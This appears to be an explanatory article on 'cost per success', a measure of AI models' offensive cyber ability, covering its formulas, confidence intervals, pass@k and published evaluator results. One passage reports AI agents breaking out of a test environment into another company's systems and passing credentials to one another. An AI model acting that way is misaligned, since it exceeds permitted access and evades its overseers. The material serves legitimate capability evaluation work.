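# Cost per successful attack as a measure of progress between AI model generations

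## Offensive security tests for AI models and the idea of a price per success

Cost per successful attack, or cost per success, is a measure of how well an AI model can attack computer systems. An evaluator has the model attempt security tasks many times, adds up the cost of all the attempts, including failures, and divides the total by the number of successes. Evaluators increasingly report it beside an older measure, the share of attempts that succeed, and it is useful for comparing a new model with its predecessor. If a break-in cost $1,000 with last year's model and costs $100 with this year's, the difference may come from the model, the tasks, the time the evaluator allowed, or the price list.

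Developers run offensive security tests on AI models because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. They publish the results in system cards, which are documents released with a model that describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, defines a model as having "High" cyber capability if it removes the existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Money is plausibly one of those bottlenecks, but a success rate alone does not show how much an attack costs.

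### How a test works

An offensive test gives the model a task with a goal that software can check. The goal is often a flag, a secret string of characters that the evaluator hides where the model can reach it only by getting past some protection. The model succeeds only if it submits the right string, so nobody has to judge how good the attempt was. People who test real systems professionally get no such clear sign of success. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for their developers, used flags as "win conditions" even where the models had to pick their own targets within a wide domain. Irregular points out that this strict criterion also keeps a model working after partial progress.

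A language model only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to a harness, which is software that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results, and supplies the instructions and any memory of earlier steps. In OpenAI's own tests, the harness connects the model to a Linux computer with common security tools ready to use. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. It ends when the model succeeds, gives up, or reaches the run limit, a ceiling on turns, tokens or dollars. Irregular allowed GPT-5.2 a thousand turns on each challenge.

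A model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Because a single run is poor evidence, evaluators repeat each task and report the success rate. In tests by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts (30%), and a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 (60%).

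Every run also costs money. Models read and write in tokens, which are short fragments of text. Developers charge per million tokens, with one price for what the model reads (input) and another for what it writes (output). A run in which the model opens many long web pages can be expensive even if the model writes almost nothing.

### Short challenges, simulated networks and real software

The smallest tasks are based on capture-the-flag contests, in which people compete to solve security puzzles. OpenAI takes publicly available contest challenges and sorts them by the knowledge they require, from high school through college to professional level. It used to report all the levels but now focuses on the professional one because the models have improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* uses a similar suite of "Atomic Challenges", each with a single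 objective, in three fields: attacks on a simulated network, finding and exploiting flaws in software, and avoiding detection. Such tasks are well defined and easy to score, but they are narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that contest challenges have attack paths scripted in advance and test isolated skills, while a real operation has to combine many skills in a disorderly environment.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can string the steps of an attack together. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses, in which experts arrange the weaknesses in sequence so that a model must get through one stage to reach the next. The corporate network on which GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in ten has 32 steps. An evaluator can count completed steps as well as completed attacks, so a run that fails halfway still gets some credit. Irregular's CyScenarioBench similarly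 requires a model to plan an operation, adapt, and recover from its own failed steps. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and they don't penalize a model for setting off an alert. OpenAI says its own ranges contain less clutter than a network in which people have worked for years, which makes the best path easier to find.

In a contest challenge or a range, somebody has planted the weakness and knows that a solution exists. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) came closer to real conditions. It used a version of Nginx, a widely deployed web server, to which competition organisers had added 14 flaws, and it showed each model the files containing the flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* removes that help. Its targets are current phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaw and does not tell the model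 where to look. Every run starts from the same configuration and has the same fixed objective, so runs remain comparable, but no one can guarantee beforehand that a given target can be breached. A model may therefore fail as much because the target is strong as because the model lacks skill.

Success on such a target is also more significant. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found a flaw in a popular database server that let a user with read-only rights take over the whole database. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it.

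Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own refusals, also report how often attacks succeed. In their tests the model is the target, and an attack succeeds when the model produces something it should have withheld. The results measure how well safeguards work. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost per success is instead a measure of a model's ability to carry out attacks, and evaluators often test this with safeguards removed. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber protections that OpenAI puts on the public version, so the cost of those runs doesn't include getting around them.

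### What a success rate leaves out

A model that solves a task in only 1% of its runs may still be useful to attackers, because many of them can simply try again. In the example in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, each run costs $1, so an attacker who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to get one success. Some will succeed within a few runs and others will pay several times the average, but the sum is small for most criminals who have a use for the result. Irregular explains that a low success rate can make a model look incapable if it is judged like a person. A person who fails repeatedly usually lacks the skill, whereas a model may have it and show it inconsistently.

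Equal success rates can also hide a large difference in cost. Two models may both succeed on 5% of runs, one at ten cents a run and the other at $100. The first needs about $2 per success and the second about $2,000. Comparing models this way assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker only the price of the run. An intruder who gets one chance at a well-guarded target before the defenders notice cares about the odds of that attempt succeeding, and Irregular accepts that cost matters less in that case.

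METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, relates the two measures using a curve that shows a model's score rising with the money spent on it. An evaluator can fix the spending and measure the score, as most published tests do, or fix the score and measure the spending needed to reach it. Cost per success is closely related to the second approach. Fixing the spending is harmless if the curve flattens early, because the exact budget then hardly matters, but it is less satisfactory if the score keeps rising with more spending.

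METR also raises a difficulty with measuring progress in dollars alone. There is some reason to think that new models reach results that the older model would almost never have reached on any budget. The older model has no meaningful price for those results, so there is no earlier price to compare with the new one. The fall in price would capture the whole improvement if each new model only did what its predecessor did at, say, a third of the price.

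### From "cost to break" to cost per success

The idea of measuring security by the cost of an attack long predates language models. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's "cost to break" as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. Schechter credited the measure to cryptographers, who had long judged a cipher by what an adversary would have to spend to break it with the latest equipment and the best known methods. This cost can be compared with the attacker's reward. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided that the thief cannot spread the expense over ten or more thefts.

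Schechter proposed using a market to measure the cost of breaking into a product. A company would offer a reward for flaws in its own product and repair each one until the reports stopped. It could then claim that a break-in cost at least as much as the reward. If someone collected a reward for a flaw in a rival's product, that reward would set an upper limit on the cost of breaking into the rival's product. Because any attacker could compete for the reward, this method estimates the cost for the cheapest one. Cost per success is instead an average over the attempts of one attacker, a given model in a given harness. It can therefore show that an attack is affordable but not that a system is safe, since another attacker may be cheaper.

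Researchers studying AI agents began dividing cost by success rate in early 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, attack sandboxed websites with 15 different weaknesses. They ran each task five times and counted it as solved if any run worked, because an attack needs to succeed only once. GPT-4 solved 11 of the 15 tasks by that standard, though only 42.7% of individual runs succeeded. They calculated the cost from individual runs, which averaged $4.19 each. Dividing that by the 42.7% success rate gives $9.81 per website.

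Two months later, the group repeated the calculation on real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws that were already public but some users would not yet have fixed, and rebuilt the affected systems in isolation. The average run used 347,000 input tokens, mostly web pages and logs, and 1,700 output tokens. At GPT-4's prices at the time, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the input cost $3.47 and the output 5 cents, for a total of $3.52 per run. Since 40% of runs succeeded, the average cost per success was $8.80.

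Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and warned that the comparison was an estimate meant to show a trend. A more serious limit is that the $8.80 covers only the use of flaws that other people had already found and written up, since GPT-4 was given the public description of each one. Without the descriptions it exploited one of the 15, and the paper gives no cost for that harder task.

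Other researchers report both cost and success without making the ratio their main result. In a revision of *HonestCyberEval* that covers models up to early 2025, Ristea and Mavroudis list each model's total cost next to the number of planted flaws it triggered. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 for $105.54, and the smaller o3-mini triggered 10 for $8.47. The cost per flaw was about $8.12 for o1-preview and $0.85 for o3-mini, a nearly tenfold difference, but o3-mini missed at least three flaws that o1-preview triggered. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that a cost-conscious user should try the cheaper model first and use the more expensive one for the flaws that remain.

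Outside security, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) bases the same ratio on economics. It treats a model as a producer whose output is sometimes defective, and calculates the cost of one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. The paper applies this measure to arithmetic, mathematics and knowledge questions, and compares the results with a human expert's fee.

AI developers began reporting the measure in their own safety documents in the second half of 2025. According to Irregular, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of a run and the average cost of a successful run for one set of security tasks. OpenAI's card of 11 December 2025 gave a "cost-per-success" for GPT-5.2 in each of the three fields of Irregular's short challenges, calculated at the prices of the earlier GPT-5. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, which cites that card,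 proposed that all evaluators report an "Expected Cost per Success" together with the success rate. Irregular's wording has since varied. Its account of GPT-5.6 Sol compares the average cost per success with that of GPT-5.5, while its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the cost of successful runs, which leaves out the money spent on failures.

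## How cost per success is calculated, and how far a few successes can be trusted

On one of the tasks for which Irregular has published costs, the average successful run cost $7.15, while the cost per success over the same set of runs was $965. Almost all of the difference is money spent on failed runs, which the $7.15 figure leaves out.

### The formula

Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every run at a task, that no run affects the next, and that the average run costs *c*. An attacker who keeps trying until a run succeeds will need 1/*p* runs on average, just as someone throwing a die needs six throws on average to get a six. The expected bill is the number of runs multiplied by the cost of each:

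cost per success = *c* / *p*

An evaluator has to estimate *p* and *c* from test runs. If the model succeeds *k* times in *n* runs and the whole test costs *C*, the estimated success rate is *k*/*n* and the estimated cost per run is *C*/*n*. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives *C*/*k*, which is how Irregular and OpenAI both define the measure.

The attacker's bill has two parts, the run that finally succeeds and the failures that come before it. Let *S* be the average cost of a successful run and *F* the average cost of a failed one. On average there are (1 − *p*)/*p* failures before the first success, so:

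cost per success = *S* + *F* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The two formulas agree because the average cost of a run, *c*, includes both successes and failures. It equals *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and dividing that by *p* gives the second formula.

People who compare optimisation algorithms, which are programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem, have used the same calculation since the 1990s. These algorithms can get stuck and have to start again, and their users count candidate solutions tried instead of dollars. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) starts from the split form and shows that it reduces to the total number of candidate solutions tried divided by the number of successes. It traces the measure to a 1997 paper by Price. *Performance Evaluation of an Advanced Local Search Evolutionary Algorithm* (Auger and Hansen, 2005) set out the theory of the measure, which later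 became known as expected running time. The "cost-of-pass" of Erol and colleagues has the same form.

All these versions assume that runs are independent. That is reasonable in a test where the evaluator resets the task each time and the model remembers nothing, but real attackers can learn from their failures. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left one another messages containing credentials and progress notes, and a later run picked up where earlier ones had stopped. When later runs build on earlier failures like this, *c*/*p* overstates the cost per success.

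Cost per success can also understate the cost of attacking a particular target if the chance of success differs between targets. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of runs against half of all targets and never succeeds against the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, which suggests 20 runs per success. But an attacker who keeps attacking one of the impossible targets will never succeed, however much they spend.

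A model can also score well on this ratio by guessing cheaply. Erol and colleagues told a small model to answer four-option science questions at random. It was right about a quarter of the time, so a correct answer cost about as much as four guesses, or $0.0002. Among models that tried to work out the answers, the lowest cost per correct answer was $8.07. Offensive tests that use flags largely avoid this problem, since a model has practically no chance of guessing a long secret string.

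### Irregular's two tasks

When Irregular proposed the measure in December 2025, it published results for one leading model on two of its own challenges:

| Task | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

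The last column can be calculated from the others. Dividing $3.81 by 0.017 gives $224, and dividing $40.18 by 0.0416 gives just under $966, which Irregular evidently rounded down.

The split formula gives the cost of a failed run, which the table does not list. On the cryptographic task, a failure cost about $3.83. An attacker could expect 58 failures before a success, so $221 of the $224 would go on failures. On the network task, a failure cost about $41.60, and 23 failures account for $959 of the $965. The model was more than twice as likely to succeed on a run at the network task, but each success cost over four times as much because the runs were about ten times as expensive. Irregular attributes part of that difference to its run limits, which were 100 turns on the cryptographic task and 1,000 on the network one.

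The split also shows which improvements in a model would matter. On the cryptographic task, halving the cost of a successful run would save $1.43 per success. Halving the cost of a failed run would save about $110, as would doubling the success rate if the runs didn't get longer. A new model could therefore halve the cost per success by ending hopeless runs sooner, without being any better at the attack itself. Readers can tell these cases apart if the evaluator publishes the success rate and the cost per run alongside the cost per success.

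A technique that raises the success rate by making the model do more work lowers the cost per success only if success rises by a larger factor than cost. Erol and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions. Majority voting, which means asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, did not reduce the lowest available cost per success on any set when they used three or four votes. Having models revise their own answers reduced it by 25% on one set and 7% on another, and made no difference on the other four. These questions had short answers, however, and revision may help more on a security task that takes hundreds of turns.

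### Why the cost of a successful run misleads

In Irregular's table, successful runs are cheaper on average than runs overall on both tasks. Irregular explains that the model stops when it reaches the goal, whereas many failed runs continue to the run limit. The average cost of a successful run therefore leaves out the failed runs, which whoever runs the model must also pay for.

Averaging the cost of successful runs alone can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that failed runs cost $20 for both an old model and a new one. The old model succeeds on 10% of runs, nearly always when it happens to find a quick solution, and its successful runs average $5. The new model succeeds on 80%, including long runs, and its successful runs average $10. The cost per success, which includes failed runs, is $185 for the old model and $15 for the new one, a twelvefold improvement. Counting only successful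 runs would make the new model look twice as expensive. The two measures are close only when nearly every run succeeds.

A successful run can cost far less than the search that produced it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations in April 2026, to look for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs. The most serious flaw found was 27 years old and would let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary network connections. The successful run cost under $50, but the whole search cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

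The $20,000 is a much better guide to what such a discovery costs, but it is not quite *c*/*p* for a single task, because the thousand runs had different chances of success. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then told it to concentrate on a different file in each run, starting with the most promising ones. A thousand more runs on the same system might therefore find less.

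The cost per success also depends on which findings count as successes. The same search produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, each cost at most about $500, but counting only flaws as serious as the 27-year-old one raises the cost to as much as $20,000 each. A parallel search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, found several important flaws in several hundred runs, for roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues do not give the cost of any single run.

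The average run in the OpenBSD search cost less than $20, so the successful run, at "under $50", may well have cost more than average. In this respect the search probably differs from Irregular's tasks. A higher cost would make sense in a search for unknown flaws, because a model that finds nothing suspicious in a file can report that and stop, whereas a promising lead takes time to confirm. The cost of a successful run can therefore be above or below the average, and either way it excludes what the attacker spent on the other runs.

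### The average bill and the actual bill

Few attackers will pay exactly the average. The chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Irregular's cryptographic task, with *p* at 1.7%, this gives the following picture:

| Runs | Approximate spending | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | $156 | 50% |
| 59 | $225 | 64% |
| 175 | $670 | 95% |

An attacker who budgets the average cost per success therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of not succeeding at all. A 95% chance of success requires about three times that budget, and this multiple is nearly the same for any task with a low success rate. On the network task, it comes to 71 runs, or about $2,850.

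Erol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their measure. They note that two models with the same expected cost can carry different risks, and suggest that the median or worst case might be more useful for some purposes. Optimisation researchers have a simple way to estimate such figures from real test data. Hansen and colleagues draw recorded runs at random, with replacement, until they draw a success, then add up the cost of all the runs drawn. Repeating this hundreds or thousands of times gives them a distribution of total costs. An evaluator could do the same with the logs of a security test and report, for example, the budget that would be enough for nine attackers in ten.

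The spread matters most to someone who needs one particular success. An attacker who wants a hundred successes on tasks like Irregular's cryptographic one would expect to pay about $22,400, and the actual total would typically differ from that by only about a tenth, because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

### How little one success reveals about the price

Evaluators have to estimate the success rate, which has so far been treated as known, and they often have very few successes to work from. The error in this estimate is usually much larger than the error from an attacker's luck.

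Irregular does not state how many runs lie behind its table. The 4.16% success rate on the network task could come from one success in 24 runs, two in 48 or four in 96. If it was one in 24, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%. A model with the lowest rate in that range would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 runs, and a model with the highest would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding no more than once. At $40.18 a run, the cost per success would be about $38,000 at the lowest rate and $190 at the highest.

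More runs narrow the range, but slowly. Each row below has the same success rate and the same cost per run, so the published cost per success would be about $965 in every case:

| Successes and runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Implied cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 24 | 0.1% to 21% | $190 to $38,000 |
| 2 in 48 | 0.5% to 14% | $280 to $7,900 |
| 4 in 96 | 1.1% to 10% | $390 to $3,500 |
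| 10 in 240 | 2.0% to 7.5% | $530 to $2,000 |

The precision of a cost-per-success estimate depends far more on the number of successes than on the number of runs. Even with ten successes, the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. The ranges in the table are also slightly too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in the cost per run, which is itself an estimate.

Irregular argues that when a success rate as low as 1.7% or 4.1% translates into a manageable cost, evaluators should treat the task as practically solved. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but not that the cost is manageable. Many criminals could afford $965, but fewer could afford $38,000, and a single success in 24 runs would not rule out the higher figure.

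Comparing model generations is harder still, because the cost per success is uncertain for both models. If successes are rare and the cost per run is well known, the 95% margin on the ratio of the two costs is about a factor of four in either direction with four successes per model. The factor is about 2.4 with ten successes each and about 1.3 with a hundred. A threefold fall in cost based on four successes per model is therefore compatible with no fall at all. Hansen and colleagues give an example from optimisation in which an algorithm that succeeds in 4 of 15 runs is not significantly better, at the usual 5% level, than one that fails in all 15.

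### When no run succeeds

If a model has no successes, its cost per success is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The failures are still evidence against a high success rate, since a model with a high rate would probably have succeeded by then.

Under the statistical rule of three, a model that fails in all *n* runs has a true success rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of *n* straight failures would be only about 5%. If each run costs *c*, the cost per success is then at least about *nc*/3, a third of the total spent.

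Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent on a task before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule of three, a success probably costs more than about $3,300 in the first case. In the second, it probably costs more than 67 cents, so the attack could still be cheap. Neither sum sets an upper limit on the cost, because the model might be unable to do the task at any price.

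Irregular also argues that a move from 0% to 1% deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a complete lack of success probably marks the limit of a model's capability. The distinction is important in principle, but a test of ordinary size can't reliably detect it. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 runs in a test. If a developer runs that test on two such models, there is a fair chance that only one will score zero, and the difference will look like a new capability. To tell whether a difference is real, the developer would need many more runs, or evidence that one model gets further through the task before failing.

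Erol and colleagues deal with zero successes differently. If a model never answers a question correctly, they treat the price as infinite, then cap it at the fee of a human expert, who they assume would get it right. The fee for a graduate-level science question is $58, for about 35 minutes' work at $100 an hour. The cap gives every question a finite starting price, so they can measure progress even on questions that no earlier model could answer. Using this method, they found that the lowest price of a correct answer to competition mathematics problems halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. On a harder set, it halved about every 7.1 months.

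The drawback is that the price of a model's work now depends partly on human wages. When Erol and colleagues replaced American pay with Indian pay, the expert's fee for a science question fell to about $29, and the average price with the small model Llama-3.1-8B dropped from $18.58 to $9.34, even though the model was the same. The assumption that an expert will reliably succeed is also harder to defend in security, since an experienced tester may spend weeks on a well-protected system and find nothing.

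### What bootstrap intervals leave out

Many evaluators calculate their margins of error with the bootstrap, which treats the recorded runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results becomes the margin of error.

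OpenAI used this method for success rates in its GPT-5.2 card and described its limits. Resampling the runs at each problem captures the randomness in the model's performance on those problems, but not all the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The intervals can also be too narrow when a success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. The card gives its cost-per-success figures without intervals.

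The bootstrap understates uncertainty when the success rate is near zero. If a model never succeeded, every resample consists entirely of failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one success in 24 runs, the bootstrap's upper limit is 12.5%, compared with 21% from the exact method. About 36% of the resamples contain no success, so their cost per success is undefined. An evaluator who discards them without saying so will report an interval that excludes the highest possible costs.

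The results of Erol and colleagues suggest that rare successes can distort the bootstrap even when nothing is discarded. They ran each model eight times per question and simulated the sampling 10,000 times. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the interval ran from $23.11 to $28.09, entirely above their own estimate of $18.58. This is probably because the cost of an unsolved question is capped at the expert's $58. If the model answered a question correctly once in eight runs, about a third of the resamples would miss that success and raise the question's cost to $58. The ranking of the models barely changed, but there is reason to doubt the dollar figures themselves.

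The exact interval is a better choice for a single task and takes no more effort. Averages over several tasks need a method that also accounts for differences between the tasks.

### Deciding how many runs to buy

Because precision depends on the number of successes, giving every task the same number of runs is wasteful. A task the model always succeeds at needs few runs, while one it succeeds at 2% of the time needs hundreds. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool for deciding during a test where further runs are worth their cost.

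The tool works both on repeated runs of one task and on the whole group of tasks given to one model. After each batch of results, it recalculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate, given the data and some prior assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes stopping when the interval is narrower than a width chosen by the evaluator, such as five percentage points, or when it has almost stopped shrinking, so that more runs would add little. If neither happens, the test continues to its planned end.

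Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because the next run might have been the first to succeed. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the test runs longer.

Pilditch tried the method on nine combinations of scoring system and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned runs. It would have made between 57% and 97% of those runs unnecessary. On the three tests with pass-or-fail scoring, which offensive security tasks normally use, the reduction was between 59% and 84%, and the average score moved by about 0.6 percentage points. None of the nine was a security test. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the main experiment never triggered the extra caution, which Pilditch checked separately. Pilditch also warns that the intervals may miss the true value too often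 when performance is close to 0%. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time contained it about 80% of the time.

The target width is a further problem for cost per success. An interval five percentage points wide is precise enough when the success rate is about 50%, because the cost per success varies by only about 5% in either direction. The same width is far too loose at low rates. For Irregular's cryptographic task, an interval from 0.5% to 5.4% would satisfy the rule, but at $3.81 a run it corresponds to anything from $70 to $760 per success. The extra caution would not help, because the estimated rate of 1.7% is just above the 1% threshold. An evaluator who cares about cost would have to choose a much smaller width for such tasks.

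A simpler approach is to fix the number of successes in advance and repeat the task until the model reaches it. Dividing the total bill by that number gives an unbiased estimate of the cost per success. At any low success rate, the typical error is about 32% with ten successes and 10% with a hundred. This can be expensive, since ten successes on Irregular's network task would take about 240 runs and $9,650. A test of a model that cannot do the task would never end, so the evaluator also needs a spending cap. If the model reaches the cap without a success, the evaluator can report a third of the cap as the lower bound on the cost per success.

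## What counts as a success, and the different solve rates

Evaluators calculate solve rates from repeated runs in several ways, but only the average success rate leads directly to a cost per success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage operations, GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 11% but solved 5 of the 11 challenges (45%) at least once. Dividing the cost of a run by 45% instead of 11% would underestimate the cost per success by a factor of about four.

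### Average success and solved at least once

A model's average success rate is higher the more reliably it succeeds. The number of tasks it solves at least once is higher the more different tasks it can do, since one success in ten runs counts as much as ten. The choice of measure can reverse the order of two models. Suppose two models each try ten tasks ten times, at $10 a run. Model A solves four of the tasks every time and never solves the other six. Model B solves eight of the tasks, each in two runs out of ten.

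| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 16% |
| Solved at least once | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cost per success | $25 | $62.50 |

Model A has the lower cost per success because its runs cost the same as Model B's and succeed more often. But its $25 per success applies to only four tasks. It cannot do the other six at any price, and Model B can do at least four of those.

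The number of tasks solved at least once also depends on how many times the evaluator runs each task. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task in a single run has a 14% chance of solving it at least once in 3 runs, 56% in 16 runs and 99% in 100 runs. These counts are comparable only if they use the same number of runs per task.

This count also reaches its ceiling early. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard short challenges, so its successor, GPT-6 Astra, could not score higher. The average success rates could still rise, and Irregular found that they went from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra in network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and only from 51% to 52% in avoiding detection.

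### pass@k

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds. An evaluator could estimate it by making exactly *k* runs and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out a better method while testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They made 200 runs at each of 164 programming problems and calculated pass@k for values of *k* up to 100. If *c* of the *n* runs at a problem succeed, their estimate is:

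pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. Model B succeeded in 2 of 10 runs at each of eight tasks. Of the 120 groups of three runs at one of those tasks, 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 for that task is 53%. Averaged over all ten tasks, including the two that Model B never solves, pass@3 is 43%. Repeating a run never changes Model A's result, so Model A scores 40% for any value of *k*, and Model B overtakes it once each task gets three attempts.

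Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives 49% instead of 53% for the same task. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because an observed rate that is too low by chance reduces the result more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it.

Applying the shortcut to an average over many tasks is a worse mistake, and the error is in the opposite direction. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance at every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. With three more attempts, it solved only about 29% of the tasks it had failed at first, so most of its failures were on tasks it could rarely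 or never do. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, solving about 93% of its first failures with more attempts. Paying for retries was therefore a much better investment with the new model, which can't be determined from the first-attempt scores alone.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score a model would get if an oracle that already knew the tests picked the best of its *k* answers. A programmer who asks for code usually has to choose an answer without knowing whether it works. Attackers can often tell which attempt worked, because it gives them access they did not have before, so pass@k is more realistic for attacks than for ordinary programming. But it is a poor basis for calculating the cost per success, because the same score can correspond to very different numbers of runs. A pass@12 of 75% over a whole task set could mean that a model always solves three quarters of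 the tasks and never the rest, or that it has an 11% chance at every task. It needs about 1.3 runs per success in the first case and about nine in the second.

An evaluator who optimises for pass@k can also make each success more expensive. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, the best temperature rose from 0.2 for a single attempt to 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature made the attempts more varied. A test designed to find at least one success may therefore show a lower average success rate than the model could achieve at another temperature.

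### The best of several models or harnesses

Some evaluators try several harnesses and report the best result, or count a task as solved if any combination of model and harness solved it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations on 898 real software flaws. Each model received a known flaw and an input that triggered it, and had to turn them into a working attack. The best combination, Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, succeeded on 157 flaws within two hours. At least one combination succeeded on 239 flaws, but that count includes some six-hour runs.

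The higher number is a fair description of what was possible with these models, but an attacker could not have known beforehand which one to use on which flaw. Excluding the six-hour runs, the five weaker combinations exploited only four flaws that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had not. Wang and colleagues' estimates of the average cost per run add up to $66 for these five combinations, so running all five on every flaw cost about $59,000, or nearly $15,000 per additional success. Running them only on the flaws that the two leaders had not exploited would still have cost more than $10,000 per additional success.

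### Three scoring rules in one safety document

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) scores each of its three kinds of security test differently. On contest challenges, OpenAI makes 16 runs per challenge and reports pass@12. On CVE-Bench, a public set of known weaknesses in web applications, it makes three runs per task and reports pass@1, the average success rate. On its simulated networks, it counts a scenario as passed if at least one run in 16 succeeds.

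With only 16 runs, pass@12 is close to counting the tasks solved at least once:

| Successes in 16 runs | Average success rate | pass@12 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No |
| 1 | 6% | 75% | Yes |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% | Yes |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | Yes |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | Yes |

A model that improves from 2 successes in 16 runs to 16 in 16 gains five percentage points on this measure, while its cost per success falls by seven eighths if the cost per run stays the same. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the contest challenges, and OpenAI concluded that peak performance had not materially changed. That conclusion is reasonable, but each success may still have become much cheaper.

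The estimate for a single challenge is also rough. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula assumes independent runs and an *n* that is reasonably large relative to *k*, and 16 is not much larger than 12. If a model has a 5% chance of success per run, its true pass@12 is 46%, but a test of 16 runs will score it 0% in 44% of cases, 75% in 37% and at least 95% in the rest. These errors partly cancel over a large set of challenges. OpenAI adds that it records the measure over "the best set of rollouts" (runs). If that means choosing the best of several groups of runs after seeing the results, the score will tend to be too high.

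The rule for simulated networks has the same weakness, and there are fewer scenarios to average it out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 passed 11. One lucky run could account for the one-scenario difference, which OpenAI called a step down.

### Why OpenAI requires consistency

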